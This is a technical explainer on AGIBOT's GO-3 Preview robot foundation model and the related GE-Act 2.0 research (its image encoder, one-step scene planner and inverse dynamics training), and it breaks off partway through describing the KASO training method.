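# AGIBOT's GO-3 Preview: how the robot foundation model is trained, improved in use and tested

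## What AGIBOT released and how robot foundation models work

GO-3 Preview is a foundation model for robots that handle objects. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT, known in China as Zhiyuan, presented it in Shanghai on 29 October 2026. Researchers call this kind of system an embodied foundation model. It is a large neural network, trained on many robot tasks, that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements.

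Yao Maoqing, a co-founder and co-president of AGIBOT who runs its embodied-intelligence business, unveiled GO-3 Preview at the company's Innovation Day, according to East Money's *智元发布最新具身基座模型GO-3 Preview 将于2026年底开源* (2026). He said the model learns at scale in pre-training, in post-training and after deployment, and that it had taken first place in three robot evaluations that week. He also said AGIBOT plans to open-source it in full by the end of 2026, together with Genie Master, a software framework that organises long jobs for a robot and records what happens on site. *智元GO-3 Preview与Genie Master计划全面开源* (Lu, 2026) reported the same claims that day.

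The fullest account of the launch, NetEase's *刚刚，国产模型拿下三大榜单第一！年底全面开源* (2026), names the three evaluations as RoboDojo, RoboTwin and RoboColiseum. It also goes further than Yao's three points and claims that robots running the model can do hundreds of tasks out of the box, and match or beat people at some difficult ones. These claims are less precise than a ranking because they depend a good deal on which tasks count and which people the robot is compared with.

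Outside China the model was a minor item in the news. AGIBOT (2026) gave the headline of its English press release to Worken, a proposed unit of robot labour, and AGIBOT's subheading lists GO-3 Preview between a hardware platform and a model for interacting with people. Peng Zhihui, AGIBOT's co-founder, president and chief technology officer, introduced the unit on stage at the Shanghai World Expo Center. Wen (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*, quotes the formula:

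Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output relative to a standard worker

Ten robots that each work eight hours without human help, at 60% of a standard worker's output, would produce 10 × 8 × 0.6 = 48 Worken. *World's Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot Work* (Koetsier, 2026) compared the measure to the full-time equivalents that finance departments use for staff. More coverage followed in early November, when six AGIBOT robots staffed a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reported that two of them "weren't good enough to keep their jobs".

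### The company behind the model

AGIBOT dates its founding to February 2023 and its first widely marketed robot series, the A2 and X1, to August 2024. *给机器人算“绩效”* (Hu, 2026) reports revenue of 300,000 yuan in 2023, 60 million in 2024, more than 1 billion in 2025 and nearly 2 billion in the first half of 2026. AGIBOT shipped about 9,700 robots in that half-year. An unnamed third-party count puts its share of the world market at over 43%, the largest of any company. Its 20,000th robot left the production line in September.

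Peng told reporters that producing more robots does not by itself add productive capacity to the real world. The largest Worken total that Hu reports is 33,480, accumulated by 300 robots used for entertainment at the Chimelong resort in Zhuhai, or about 112 each. AGIBOT calculates these figures itself, and it is not obvious what a standard worker's output would be when the job is to entertain visitors. The fleet has also needed many human attendants, at first one for each robot and later one for every three. The target is one for every ten by the end of 2026. A model that handles more situations unaided would reduce staffing costs, which gives AGIBOT a commercial reason to want its models to keep learning after deployment.

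### How a robot policy works

A robot foundation model is built around a policy, the function that chooses the robot's next actions from what it observes and the instruction it was given. For example, a robot with two arms, a camera on its head and one on each wrist might be given the instruction "take the cup from the shelf".

At a given moment the policy receives the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. The joint positions matter because an image alone may not show how far an elbow has bent, or where a hand is when a shelf hides it. From these inputs the policy computes a short sequence of actions, usually called a chunk:

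(a₁, a₂, …, a_H) = π(images, joint positions, instruction)

Here π is the policy, H is the number of steps in the chunk, and each a is a list of target values for the motors. Suppose that each arm has seven joints and a gripper. One action is then a list of 16 numbers. If the robot carries out 30 actions a second and the chunk covers one second, the policy has to produce 480 numbers at once. (These figures are only an illustration, and real robots differ.)

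The robot carries out all or the first part of the chunk, takes new images and computes the next chunk. An early chunk moves the hand towards the shelf, and later ones turn the wrist, close the gripper and lift the cup clear. Nobody writes a rule that divides the job into these steps or enters the cup's coordinates. If someone pushes the cup a few centimetres to the left, the next images show its new position, and a good policy adjusts the movement. Longer chunks make the motion smoother, but the robot acts on old information for longer.

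Most policies learn first by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the images, joint positions and commands. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the actions it computes are close to the recorded ones. Simply minimising the average error can produce a path that no one demonstrated. If half of the demonstrators reach round a bottle on its left and half on its right, the average path goes straight through the bottle. To avoid this, many recent policies start from random numbers and refine them step by step into one coherent chunk of actions that goes either left or right.

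A deeper problem with imitation is that the recordings cover only what the demonstrators happened to do and see. A small error takes the robot's hand to a position that no recording contains, which makes the next action a little worse, and the errors build up. Unfamiliar surroundings cause the same problem. NetEase gives the example of a robot that has memorised how to grasp a few particular cups in a laboratory and then stalls in a real convenience store, where the light, background and packaging are new. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests use scenes, lighting or objects that are absent from the training data. In a zero-shot test, the model has had no training on the specific task.

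### Predicting actions, or predicting the scene as well

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that maps images and an instruction directly to actions. It usually begins as a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from large numbers of captioned images and texts to connect the word "cup" with the look of a cup. Engineers then train it on recorded robot actions to produce motor commands. It learns about movement mostly from these recordings, which are expensive because somebody has to operate a robot to make them.

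A world-action model (WAM) adds a prediction of how the scene will change and uses that prediction to choose actions. *ACG-WAM* (2026), a paper from the Beijing Institute of Technology and the robot maker LimX Dynamics, describes the family as models that learn visual prediction and robot actions jointly. One common way to arrange this has two steps:

predicted scene = F(current scene, instruction)

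actions = G(current scene, predicted scene, joint positions)

For the cup, F describes a near future in which the gripper surrounds the cup, and G computes the movements that lead there from the present scene. Engineers call G an inverse dynamics model (IDM) because it infers actions from the change they produce. The main advantage of this approach is that F can learn from far more data than a VLA's action output can. Any video of someone taking a cup from a shelf is useful to F, even without motor commands, because it shows what happens next.

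The description of the scene can be a set of latents, compressed numerical descriptions that stand in for pixels. *Genie Envisioner* (2025), an earlier AGIBOT project, introduced GE-Act, a model that attaches an action decoder of 160 million parameters to a much larger video-prediction network. The video network processes the first camera views, a few recent frames and the instruction. Alongside it, the decoder starts from random action values and refines them using the video network's internal features at each layer. Because GE-Act works with latents, it can move the robot without rendering the predicted video.

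Prediction, however, takes computing time inside the control loop, while the robot waits for its next chunk of actions. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), the successor paper, argues that most WAMs make this worse by borrowing their latents from general video generators, which compress images too little and learn to reproduce how a video looks, whether or not the details matter for control. *ACG-WAM* objects that the usual training objectives give no explicit target for the geometric consequences of an action. A predicted scene can look plausible while the fingers are two centimetres from where they need to be. A WAM has more to learn from than a VLA, but it also makes an additional prediction that can fail, so it is not simply a better VLA.

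### From GO-1 to GO-3

AGIBOT's models have moved from one side of this divide to the other. The company released GO-1 (Genie Operator-1) on 10 March 2025. The launch release, carried by The Manila Times (2025), describes the model's design as Vision-Language-Latent-Action (ViLLA), which joins a vision-language model to a mixture of experts, a network with specialised parts. The new element was the latent action, a learned code for the change between one video frame and a later one. A person's hand and a robot's hand closing round a cup yield similar codes, so the model could learn from videos of people as well as from robot recordings. In the release, AGIBOT also promised "continuous self-evolution", nineteen months before GO-3 Preview, whose main theme is learning during use.

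GO-2 followed on 9 April 2026. CnTechPost's *Agibot unveils GO-2 model to bridge AI reasoning and robotic action* (2026) reports that AGIBOT intended it to close the "semantic-motor gap", where a model plans correctly but the robot executes the plan badly. To do this, GO-2 uses an action chain-of-thought. Language models often answer better when they write out intermediate steps first, and GO-2 applies the same idea to movement, with descriptions of intended motion as the intermediate steps. AGIBOT's *The Unity of Reasoning and Action* says that GO-2 drew on tens of thousands of hours of interaction data.

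In April 2026, AGIBOT listed GO-2, a ViLLA model, separately from GE-2, a world-action model, in its product range. GO-3 Preview appears to combine the two lines. NetEase reports that the new model's architecture, the World Reasoning Action Model (WRAM), combines understanding the task, predicting the future and generating the action in a single process, and relies on three mechanisms. A control-oriented autoencoder (CoAE) compresses the camera images while keeping what matters for movement. A single-step visual planner (SVP) predicts the future scene in one pass through the network. Knowledge-aligned selective optimization (KASO) is a training rule that uses only predicted futures compatible with the robot's recorded action.

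### Learning before, during and after preparation for a job

AGIBOT's central claim concerns when the model learns, and the three stages differ in both their data and their aim.

Pre-training is broad training on many tasks. The model is trained on examples with cups, boxes, drawers and cloth in many places, which should give it general skills. NetEase says that AGIBOT enlarged both the model and the data for GO-3, and built AGIBOT WORLD 2026, a dataset of real-robot recordings with on the order of a million entries. That figure is the size of the dataset and doesn't show how much data GO-3 Preview was trained on.

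In post-training, engineers try to make the model faster and more reliable on a few chosen tasks. For a shop, the robot might practise taking the shop's own cups from its shelves. Engineers then train the model on these attempts, including failed ones if the method allows it. The gains may not carry over to other tasks, and heavy specialisation can erode the general skills the model learned in pre-training.

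Post-deployment learning draws on the robot's own work on site. Suppose the shop starts selling a taller cup, and the robot knocks it over twice before it succeeds. A conventional robot would make the same mistake the next day. A system that learns after deployment records the attempts, then might update the policy's parameters or only store a note about how to approach tall cups. Both count as learning in ordinary speech, but storing a note can leave the model unchanged.

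AGIBOT uses the term Physical RSI for recursive self-improvement by robots during real work. Lu's report credits the first demonstration of it in a real setting to Genie Master, the framework that runs around the model, so improvement in a shop may owe more to that framework than to GO-3 Preview. According to NetEase's survey of the field, learning after deployment now works on real robots but still needs people to intervene.

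AGIBOT calls improvement at all three stages "scaling". The term comes from language-model research, where larger models, more data and more computing have brought fairly predictable gains. Showing scaling in this sense requires varying the amount of data or practice and measuring the result at several points, so a single high score, or even three first places, is not enough evidence.

### What is known of GO-3 Preview itself

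The measurements that would help here come mostly from two research papers connected with AGIBOT, and neither paper is a report on GO-3 Preview.

*GE-Act 2.0* appeared in September 2026, a month before the launch. It describes a world-action model with components that have the same names as those in WRAM, and its CoAE supplies latents to both an SVP and an inverse dynamics model. Names this specific are unlikely to match by coincidence, so GO-3 Preview very probably grew out of the same research. But AGIBOT could have kept the names while changing the components' size, training data or connections, and "Preview" suggests that the model is still changing. The notices by Lu and East Money do not link GO-3 Preview to the paper or give the model's parameter count or training hours, so its size and the amount of data used to train it are best treated as unknown.

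The other paper is about Collective Experience Learning (CEL), a method in which robots pool their experience to improve one shared policy, which is then sent back to all of them. It is relevant to AGIBOT's claims about post-training and work on site, but its experiments used π0, a policy from the American company Physical Intelligence, not GO-3.

The results in *GE-Act 2.0* are evidence about that model and its design, while the CEL experiments test a training method on π0. These results can make AGIBOT's claims for GO-3 Preview more or less believable, but neither paper measures GO-3 Preview's performance.

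## Compressing camera images and predicting the next scene

Before a world-action model can predict a scene, an encoder has to turn each camera image into latents. The model's builder can take that encoder from an existing video generator or train a new one for robot control. A reused encoder has already learned from a huge range of scenes. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* argues for reuse on the grounds that a network that has learned how objects slide, fall and fold needs fewer robot demonstrations afterwards. Its example is Cosmos 3, a family of models that NVIDIA trained on roughly 348 million videos and 767 million images.

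AGIBOT's researchers trained their own control-oriented autoencoder (CoAE) because they judged that the latents (compressed image representations) from existing autoencoders were too large and gave too much weight to appearance. According to *GE-Act 2.0*, standard video autoencoders shrink each side of an image only 8- or 16-fold, and their training can penalize an error in the grain of a wooden table as much as an error in the gap between a finger and a cup. AGIBOT's measurements below are of GE-Act 2.0, not GO-3 Preview.

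### How CoAE learns

An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image o into latents z, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image ô from them. If the rebuilt image is close to the original, the latents have kept most of what was in it. CoAE's reconstruction loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, has three terms:

L_rec = ‖ô − o‖² + λ_perc · L_perc(ô, o) + λ_gan · L_gan(ô)

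The first term measures the squared differences between pixel values. Used alone, it tends to produce blurry images, because when the latents have lost an edge's exact position, a blurred edge gives a smaller average error than a sharp one that may be in the wrong place. The perceptual term L_perc runs both images through a separate image network and compares the resulting features, so a smeared edge raises the loss more than a slight shift in texture does. For the adversarial term L_gan, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from camera images, and the loss rises when it succeeds. The weights λ set how much each term counts.

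A good reconstruction does not guarantee that another network can easily work out from the latents where the gripper is, or which object is a cup. CoAE therefore has a second loss, which pulls its latents towards the features of three existing vision networks, called teachers:

L_align = Σₖ λₖ · (1 − cos(gₖ(z), Gₖ(o))), for k = 1, 2, 3

Gₖ(o) is the list of features that teacher k computes from the image, and gₖ is a learned layer that translates CoAE's latents into that teacher's format. The cosine is 0 when the two lists are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same direction, which makes the loss zero. The teachers' parameters stay fixed while CoAE trains. SigLIP 2 was trained on images paired with text, so its features relate to words. V-JEPA 2.1 was trained on video, and its features capture structure in space and time. DINOv3 supplies detailed features for each small area of the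 image. The full training loss is L_rec + L_align.

The researchers initialized CoAE by copying the parameters they could from DC-AE, an existing autoencoder with the same spatial compression, and widened its latents from 128 numbers to 512. The paper's description of training "from scratch" therefore fits the scene predictor and the inverse dynamics model better than it fits the encoder.

The compression is severe. CoAE shrinks each side of the image 64-fold, so a frame of 256 × 384 pixels becomes a grid of 4 × 6 cells. Each cell is one token, a list of 512 numbers that later networks process as a unit, and the frame has 24 of them. At 16-fold downsampling the grid would be 16 × 24, or 384 tokens, and at 8-fold it would be 1,536. The difference matters because a transformer, the type of network that predicts the future scene, compares tokens with one another in pairs. With one-sixteenth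 as many tokens there are 256 times fewer pairs. (Other parts of the network become only 16 times cheaper, so the overall saving is somewhere in between.)

The drawback is that each token has to represent a patch of 64 × 64 pixels. CoAE compresses the patch's 12,288 colour values into 512 numbers. A zip's slider or the rim of a cup may take up only a small part of one patch.

### What the encoder probes measured

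To test whether the compressed images keep enough information, the researchers froze CoAE, its three teachers and DC-AE, and trained the same small two-layer network on the output of each. The network inferred the robot's recorded actions from the current and later camera frames. They trained it on 400 samples from one task, in which a robot sorts many items on a cluttered shelf, and tested it on another 100 samples of the same task.

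A second probe tested the link to language. A network received an image and an instruction and classified whether they matched. Half of the instructions came from other episodes. The probe used 5,000 simulated episodes spread evenly over ten tasks.

| Encoder | Tokens per frame | Numbers per token | Action error | Caption-match error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAE | 24 | 512 | 0.01673 | 2.05% |
| DC-AE | 24 | 128 | 0.02573 | 2.71% |
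| DINOv3 | 384 | 1,024 | 0.01273 | 2.75% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 384 | 1,024 | 0.01487 | 4.15% |
| SigLIP 2 | 96 | 2,048 | 0.03138 | 3.28% |

The action error is the mean absolute difference between the recovered and recorded action values. CoAE's error is 31% higher than DINOv3's and about 13% higher than V-JEPA 2.1's, but it uses one-sixteenth as many tokens. DC-AE's error is 54% higher than CoAE's.

The test used only 100 samples from one shelf and a single split of the data, so the order of CoAE and V-JEPA 2.1 could easily change in a repeat. The gap between CoAE and DC-AE is large enough to take more seriously, but its cause is unclear. *GE-Act 2.0* attributes it to training on manipulation video together with the three teachers, and notes that DC-AE has the same downsampling. But CoAE also keeps four times as many numbers per token, and no experiment separates the effect of this extra width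 from that of the teachers. The probe also used real future frames, so it shows that actions can be recovered from accurate frames, which is easier than recovering them from predicted ones.

The caption-match figures are harder to interpret. SigLIP 2 learned from text and images together, yet it did worse on this measure than DC-AE, which was trained without language alignment. One possible reason is that the probe stayed connected to a vision-language model, which could supply part of the answer regardless of the encoder. The figures still make it unlikely that CoAE's compression destroys the information needed to connect a scene with an instruction, but they give little evidence about whether a robot would succeed more often with CoAE than with another encoder.

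### Why multi-step prediction is a problem

Once the current images are in latent form, the single-step visual planner (SVP) predicts the latents of future images. Video generators normally do this by diffusion or the closely related method of flow matching. They start from random noise and remove it gradually, running a large network once per step.

Those passes slow down a control loop. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 190 milliseconds for a model that skips the prediction, more than four times faster than existing models that predict a video first. The slower models therefore need over three-quarters of a second for each chunk of actions. A robot running at 30 actions a second could carry out about 23 actions in that time.

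AGIBOT's earlier design avoided some of the delay by not finishing the prediction. In *Genie Envisioner*, the video model runs at 5 Hz and passes its internal features to an action model that runs at 30 Hz. However, the action model can only work with features from that video model, and it cannot train separately on AGIBOT's many recordings that lack an instruction, such as failed attempts and aimless play.

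Connecting a separate action model to a finished prediction creates a training problem. If the predicted scene leads to a wrong elbow angle, training has to trace the error back through every computation that produced the scene to correct the planner. With ten denoising steps, that means storing and differentiating ten passes through a network with billions of parameters, rather than the single pass needed with one step. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) uses a one-step generator for the same reason, although its model generates actions directly and doesn't predict a scene.

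Distillation can also cut the number of steps, by training a fast model to imitate a slow one. AGIBOT used it for *Genie Envisioner Sim v2.0*, its video simulator for testing robot policies. SVP learns to predict in one step from the start, without a slower model to imitate.

### Reaching the end in one step

SVP uses a method called MeanFlow, which Geng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*, developed for images. Let z be the latents of a recorded future and ε a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes the two in varying proportions:

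z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

z_t is pure noise at t = 1 and the recorded future at t = 0. Ordinary flow matching trains a network to predict the velocity v, the rate at which z_t changes with t at a given point. To generate a new future, the computer starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the velocity back to t = 0 in small steps.

Taking one large step fails because the path is curved. In the bottle example from imitation, suppose a single number represents the hand's future position, with −1 to the left of the bottle, 0 in the bottle and +1 to the right. Half of the demonstrations go left and half go right. If the random starting value is 0.4, this noise contains no information about which side the hand should take, so the network's best velocity leads to the average of the two futures, which is 0. That velocity is 0.4, and one full step gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which puts the hand in the bottle.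 Two half-steps are only slightly better, ending at about 0.38. Ten steps follow the curve closely enough to end at 1.

MeanFlow trains the network to output the average velocity u over a whole interval, from t back to an earlier time r:

u(z_t, r, t) = (1 / (t − r)) · ∫ v(z_τ, τ) dτ, integrated from r to t

Multiplying the average velocity by the length of the interval gives the exact displacement, so z_r = z_t − (t − r) · u. For the complete path from noise to a clean future:

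z₀ = z₁ − u(z₁, 0, 1)

In the example, the path goes from 0.4 to 1, so the average velocity is −0.6. One step gives 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1, the right-hand side of the bottle. A starting value of −0.4 would have led to the left-hand side.

The network still has to learn u, and calculating the integral for every training sample would cost more than the method saves. Geng, Deng and colleagues instead differentiated the definition with respect to t, which yields a relation without an integral:

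u = v − (t − r) · du/dt

The last factor is the rate at which the average velocity changes along the path. In the bottle example, this rate is 1 at the start, so the result is again 0.4 − 1 × 1 = −0.6. Computing the rate takes one additional derivative calculation on the network.

The original training procedure was unstable because its target depended on the network's own output. *Improved Mean Flows* (Geng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rearranged the relation so that the network's combined output, u + (t − r) · du/dt, is trained to match a fixed target, ε − z. It also added a second output for the ordinary velocity, which makes the derivative less noisy. SVP adopts both changes. It sets r equal to t for three-quarters of its training samples, which makes the correction zero and reduces the task to ordinary flow matching. The remaining samples train the longer jumps.

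On a standard test of generating 256 × 256 images, the original method scored an FID of 3.43 in one step and the improved version 1.72. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, and lower is better. These scores show that one-step generation can work well for single images made from a category label, such as a breed of dog. They don't measure how well it works for SVP, where a future scene has to be consistent with the current one and across several cameras.

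Researchers disagree somewhat about how much computation the derivative requires. Geng, Deng and colleagues say it takes less than 20% of training time for images. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, describe such derivatives as computationally demanding and liable to destabilise training at the scale of video models, and use a different method for their own one-pass model. AGIBOT did train a 2.5-billion-parameter planner this way, probably helped by the small number of tokens.

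### What SVP receives and predicts

SVP takes in the latents of the current images from three cameras and the instruction. The meaning of an instruction such as "place it behind the red bowl" depends on the scene, so a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3.5-2B, first processes the text together with the image from the robot's head camera. SVP uses only the features at the word positions, which by then also contain information from the image. A learned gate mixes features from all 25 layers of the vision-language model, because different layers represent wording and spatial relations to different degrees.

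SVP predicts six future frames for each camera. Four dense frames, evenly spaced over the next 52 time steps, show the movement in detail. At 30 steps a second, they fall about 0.43, 0.87, 1.30 and 1.73 seconds ahead. Two sparse frames extend to the end of the current part of the job, such as when the cup is off the shelf. If that part takes six seconds, the sparse frames fall at about 3.9 and 6 seconds.

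This schedule saves a lot of computing, because the six chosen frames take 144 tokens per camera, while all 180 frames of those six seconds would take 4,320. Adding the current frame brings the total to 7 × 24 = 168 tokens per camera, or 504 for three cameras. During generation, the current frames stay fixed and only the future frames start as noise, which ties the prediction to what the robot sees now. In every third layer of the network, tokens from different cameras also exchange information, so that when a hand closes on the cup in the head view, it can also do so in the wrist view.

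### Speed and quality of the predictions

*GE-Act 2.0* gives no running time for SVP, so the claim that one-step prediction is fast enough rests on the design and on results from similar models. The paper also gives no score for the quality of SVP's predicted frames, and it has no experiment that replaces CoAE or SVP with an alternative while leaving the other parts unchanged.

The design at least shows how much time is available. The robot carries out 30 actions, one second of movement, between predictions. Each cycle needs one pass through SVP's generator and several through the smaller inverse dynamics model, which turns the predicted frames into actions. If the whole cycle took 0.2 seconds and the robot waited for it, the robot would stand still for a sixth of the time. (The 0.2 seconds is an assumption for illustration.)

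Better evidence of the predictions' quality is indirect. The inverse dynamics model never receives the instruction, so it can only learn which cup to take from the predicted frames. If the robot goes to the right cup, those frames must have shown which one it was. In 295 trials with several plausible objects or containers on the table, the robot made contact with only the correct one 83.1% of the time. For instructions that depend on order, such as "second from the left", the rate was 13.3% when picking up an object and 26.7% when putting one down. In most of those trials, the error probably began in the planner or in the vision-language model that gives it the instruction.

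### How a prediction goes wrong

A prediction can be blurred, physically implausible or too coarse. The three faults affect the robot differently.

The prediction blurs when the network averages several possible futures, as in the single large step that ended inside the bottle. A good one-step model should avoid this by turning different random numbers into different clear futures. If training has not fully succeeded, the gripper may appear as a smear between two positions, and the resulting actions may match neither position. CoAE keeps its decoder, so engineers can turn the predicted latents back into an image and check for this smear.

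Some implausible predictions are just as visible, as when a cup changes shape or passes through a shelf. Small deviations are more troublesome. *GE-Act 2.0* demonstrates this with a toy system in which three numbers stand for a scene, and the third is always zero in the recorded data. The generator's predictions for the third number were slightly off zero. An action model trained only on recorded scenes had never learned what to do with such values, and in the run that the researchers display, its actions spread out widely when they should have formed two clear groups. Yet this generator matched the distribution of recorded scenes more closely than any other version in the experiment, so it would have ranked first on a video-quality score. The researchers had magnified the third number to expose the weakness, and in two of five runs the damage was slight or absent. *World-Action Models for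 Robot Learning and Control*, a survey by Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), gives the same warning about world models in general.

A planner that uses 24 tokens per frame is most likely to fail by losing detail. It predicts the hand's position to within about a patch but misses the exact contact between finger and handle. A real robot would then reach for the correct object and fumble the grasp. A slippery gripper or a poor inverse dynamics model causes the same behaviour, so the robot's failures alone are not enough to determine how much detail the compression removed.

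Unfamiliar surroundings are also difficult for a planner trained mainly on robot and manipulation video. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that scores each kind of change separately, GE-Act 2.0 succeeded in 94.1% of trials with altered camera positions but only 60.5% with altered backgrounds. Two competing VLAs, StarVLA and π0.5, scored 95.7% and 94.1% with altered backgrounds. GE-Act 2.0's lower score may result from giving up the broad experience that comes with a pretrained generator, although the test does not evaluate the planner separately from the rest of the system.

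### Other world-action designs

The design most similar to AGIBOT's is LingBot-VA 2.0, from the Chinese company Robbyant. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view of borrowed video generators in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, published in July 2026. Their encoder also combines reconstruction with alignment to a frozen network, but it uses one teacher instead of CoAE's three, and it shrinks each side of the image 16-fold. Unlike CoAE, it also compresses over time, by merging groups of four frames. LingBot-VA 2.0 hides much of the remaining delay by predicting the next scene while the robot is still moving, then correcting the prediction with the newest camera image. Zhang and colleagues report a peak rate of 225 actions a second.

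NVIDIA keeps the whole pretrained generator in its robot policies based on Cosmos 3, which produce actions and a video of their expected result together. The 4-billion-parameter version outputs 32 actions per pass and controls a robot at 15 Hz on Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to mount on the robot. To support broad pre-training, NVIDIA compares two policies that had the same final training. On a simulated benchmark, the policy that started from a model already trained on many kinds of action succeeded in 36.8% of trials, compared with 28.1% for the other. Both began with a pretrained video model, so the comparison does not test AGIBOT's alternative.

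Fast-WAM tests whether a robot needs to predict future video at run time. Yuan and colleagues trained Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator, to predict video and actions together, then left out the video prediction when running the robot. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, this model succeeded in 91.8% of trials. A version that predicted the future first reached 91.3%, so the extra computing brought no gain. Removing video prediction from training as well lowered the success rate to 83.8%. On this evidence, learning to predict video helps mainly by improving the network's internal features, and SVP's computation at run time would be largely wasted.

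Kapoor and colleagues got a very different result in November 2026. They trained both kinds of model on DROID, a large and varied collection of real robot recordings, using the same Wan2.2 generator. On tasks absent from the training data, the Fast-WAM design succeeded in 9.2% of simulated trials and the design that predicted the future succeeded in 96.7%. On a real robot, the success rates were 13.3% and 80.0%. The model without a predicted future often handled objects unrelated to the instruction, or stopped trying to grasp the right object after one miss.

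The two findings are compatible because the RoboTwin test scenes varied in the same way as the randomised scenes in the models' 25,000 training demonstrations. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. The two designs were within about one percentage point of each other on familiar tasks, and the gap widened as objects and instructions changed. Predicting the next scene seems to matter most in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones AGIBOT cares about in shops and factories. The real-robot comparison covers only three tasks with 20 trials each, but a difference of 67 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

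Kapoor and colleagues' model, iWAM, starts from random noise, makes one pass through the video network and gives the intermediate features to the action model without producing a clean scene. It came close to the success rate of full prediction with about one-sixth of the delay, which suggests that the predicted scene need not be complete. SVP also makes one pass, but it finishes the scene. That may be more than the robot needs to choose its next action, but it lets engineers inspect the result and train the inverse dynamics model on real recordings before connecting it to the planner.

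## Turning a predicted scene into movements

In GE-Act 2.0, the inverse dynamics model (IDM) turns the planner's predicted frames into target joint positions. AGIBOT's researchers first trained it alone, on recordings that contain both the movement and its result. Connecting it to the planner was harder, because the planner can predict one way of doing a job when the recorded action comes from another.

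### The inverse dynamics model

The IDM has 560 million parameters, compared with 2.5 billion for the planner. It receives the latents of the current images from all three cameras, the latents of the predicted frames and the positions of the robot's joints. It also receives a learned code that identifies the type of robot it is controlling.

Its main output is a sequence of 52 dense actions, which cover the same 1.73 seconds as the planner's four dense frames. Each action lists up to 32 target joint positions, with zeros filling unused places in the list. The robot carries out only the first 30 actions before the next prediction.

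The IDM also produces two sparse actions, which correspond to the planner's two distant frames. The robot never executes them. They are meant to make the network account for where the movement is heading, and they have a tenth of the weight of the dense actions in training.

To generate actions, the IDM uses ordinary flow matching, the multi-step method that the planner avoids. Let a be the recorded action sequence and ε a list of random numbers:

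a_t = t · ε + (1 − t) · a

L(a; o, s, z) = average of ‖v(a_t, t; o, s, z) − (ε − a)‖²

Here o stands for the current latents, s for the joint positions, z for the future latents and v for the network's output. The average is over random choices of t and ε. When the robot runs, the IDM turns noise into an action in five steps. Five steps are practical because the network is fairly small and training never has to backpropagate through all of them.

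During this separate training, a and z come from the same recording, so they always match. The researchers also blurred the latents slightly and added noise to them, which should help the IDM tolerate imperfect predictions later.

### The validity gap

When the researchers connect the two networks, they give the IDM predicted futures instead of recorded ones and use the error in its actions to correct both the IDM and the planner. The target action still comes from the recording, so it may not match the predicted future. *GE-Act 2.0* calls this mismatch the validity gap.

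Take the bottle example again, with half of the demonstrators passing on the left and half on the right. On the way to a cup, the hand's sideways position in centimetres, with the bottle at 0, might be:

| Path | Start | Approaching | Beside the bottle | Leaving | At the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −8 | −12 | −8 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

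Training draws a recording in which the hand goes left. From the same starting scene and instruction, the planner happens to predict a hand going right. The IDM therefore receives a picture of the right-hand path with −12 as the correct answer. On another occasion the same picture comes with +12. If the model has to give a single number y, its average squared error is:

½ · (y + 12)² + ½ · (y − 12)² = y² + 144

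The error is smallest at y = 0, the middle of the bottle, so training favours a movement that collides with it. The movement that fits the picture, y = 12, has an error of 288, twice the error at y = 0.

The real IDM starts from random numbers, so it can produce either path. But it still learns to ignore the picture when choosing a side, so it may go left when the plan shows right. This matters a good deal in GE-Act 2.0, where the predicted frames are the IDM's only information about which cup to take.

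A better planner would not solve the problem. Even if its predicted futures were perfectly realistic and showed each side in the right proportion, half of them would still not match the recording, because the planner predicts without access to the recorded action. The same mismatch arises when a robot can grasp now or a moment later, or when two objects on the table fit the instruction.

Using only the new action loss on predicted futures, L_E2E, has a further drawback: it can overwrite what the planner and the IDM learned separately. The researchers therefore tested a version that keeps both original losses:

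L = L_E2E + L_SVP + 0.1 · L_IDM

L_SVP continues to train the planner on recorded video, and L_IDM continues to train the IDM on matching pairs of future and action. In the bottle example those pairs always connect the right-hand picture with +12, but their weight is small. The best single answer becomes (0.1 × 12 + 1 × 0) / 1.1, or about 1.1 centimetres, and the hand still hits the bottle. (This assumes that the IDM treats recorded and predicted pictures alike.)

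### How KASO selects a future

Knowledge-aligned selective optimization (KASO) keeps these three losses and changes only which predicted futures enter L_E2E. Each training step works as follows:

1. The planner turns four different sets of random numbers into four candidate futures. The computer stores the random numbers, but not the intermediate results that it would need for a training update.
2. The computer mixes the recorded action with a large amount of noise: ã = 0.95 · ε + 0.05 · a.
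3. The IDM processes ã once with the recorded future z and once with each candidate ẑₙ. The other inputs stay the same, so any difference in output comes from the future.
4. Each candidate receives a score, Eₙ = average of ‖v(ã; ẑₙ) − v(ã; z)‖² over the 52 dense actions. The candidate with the lowest score wins.
5. The planner regenerates the winner from its stored random numbers, this time with the intermediate results. The IDM computes its usual loss with fresh noise, and the error updates both networks.

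The heavy noise in step 2 makes the score depend on the predicted frames. With only a little noise, ã would almost be the recorded path, and the IDM could recover the leftward movement from ã whatever the predicted frames contained. At 95% noise, it has to infer the movement from the predicted frames, so Eₙ is roughly the squared difference between the recorded movement and the one those frames imply. If a recording passes the bottle at −12 and four candidates imply +12, −10, +11 and −13, their scores are about 576, 4, 529 and 1. KASO keeps the k candidates with the lowest scores. The researchers set k = 1, so it trains only on the −13 candidate and discards the rest, including the −10 candidate, which also shows a good pass on the left.

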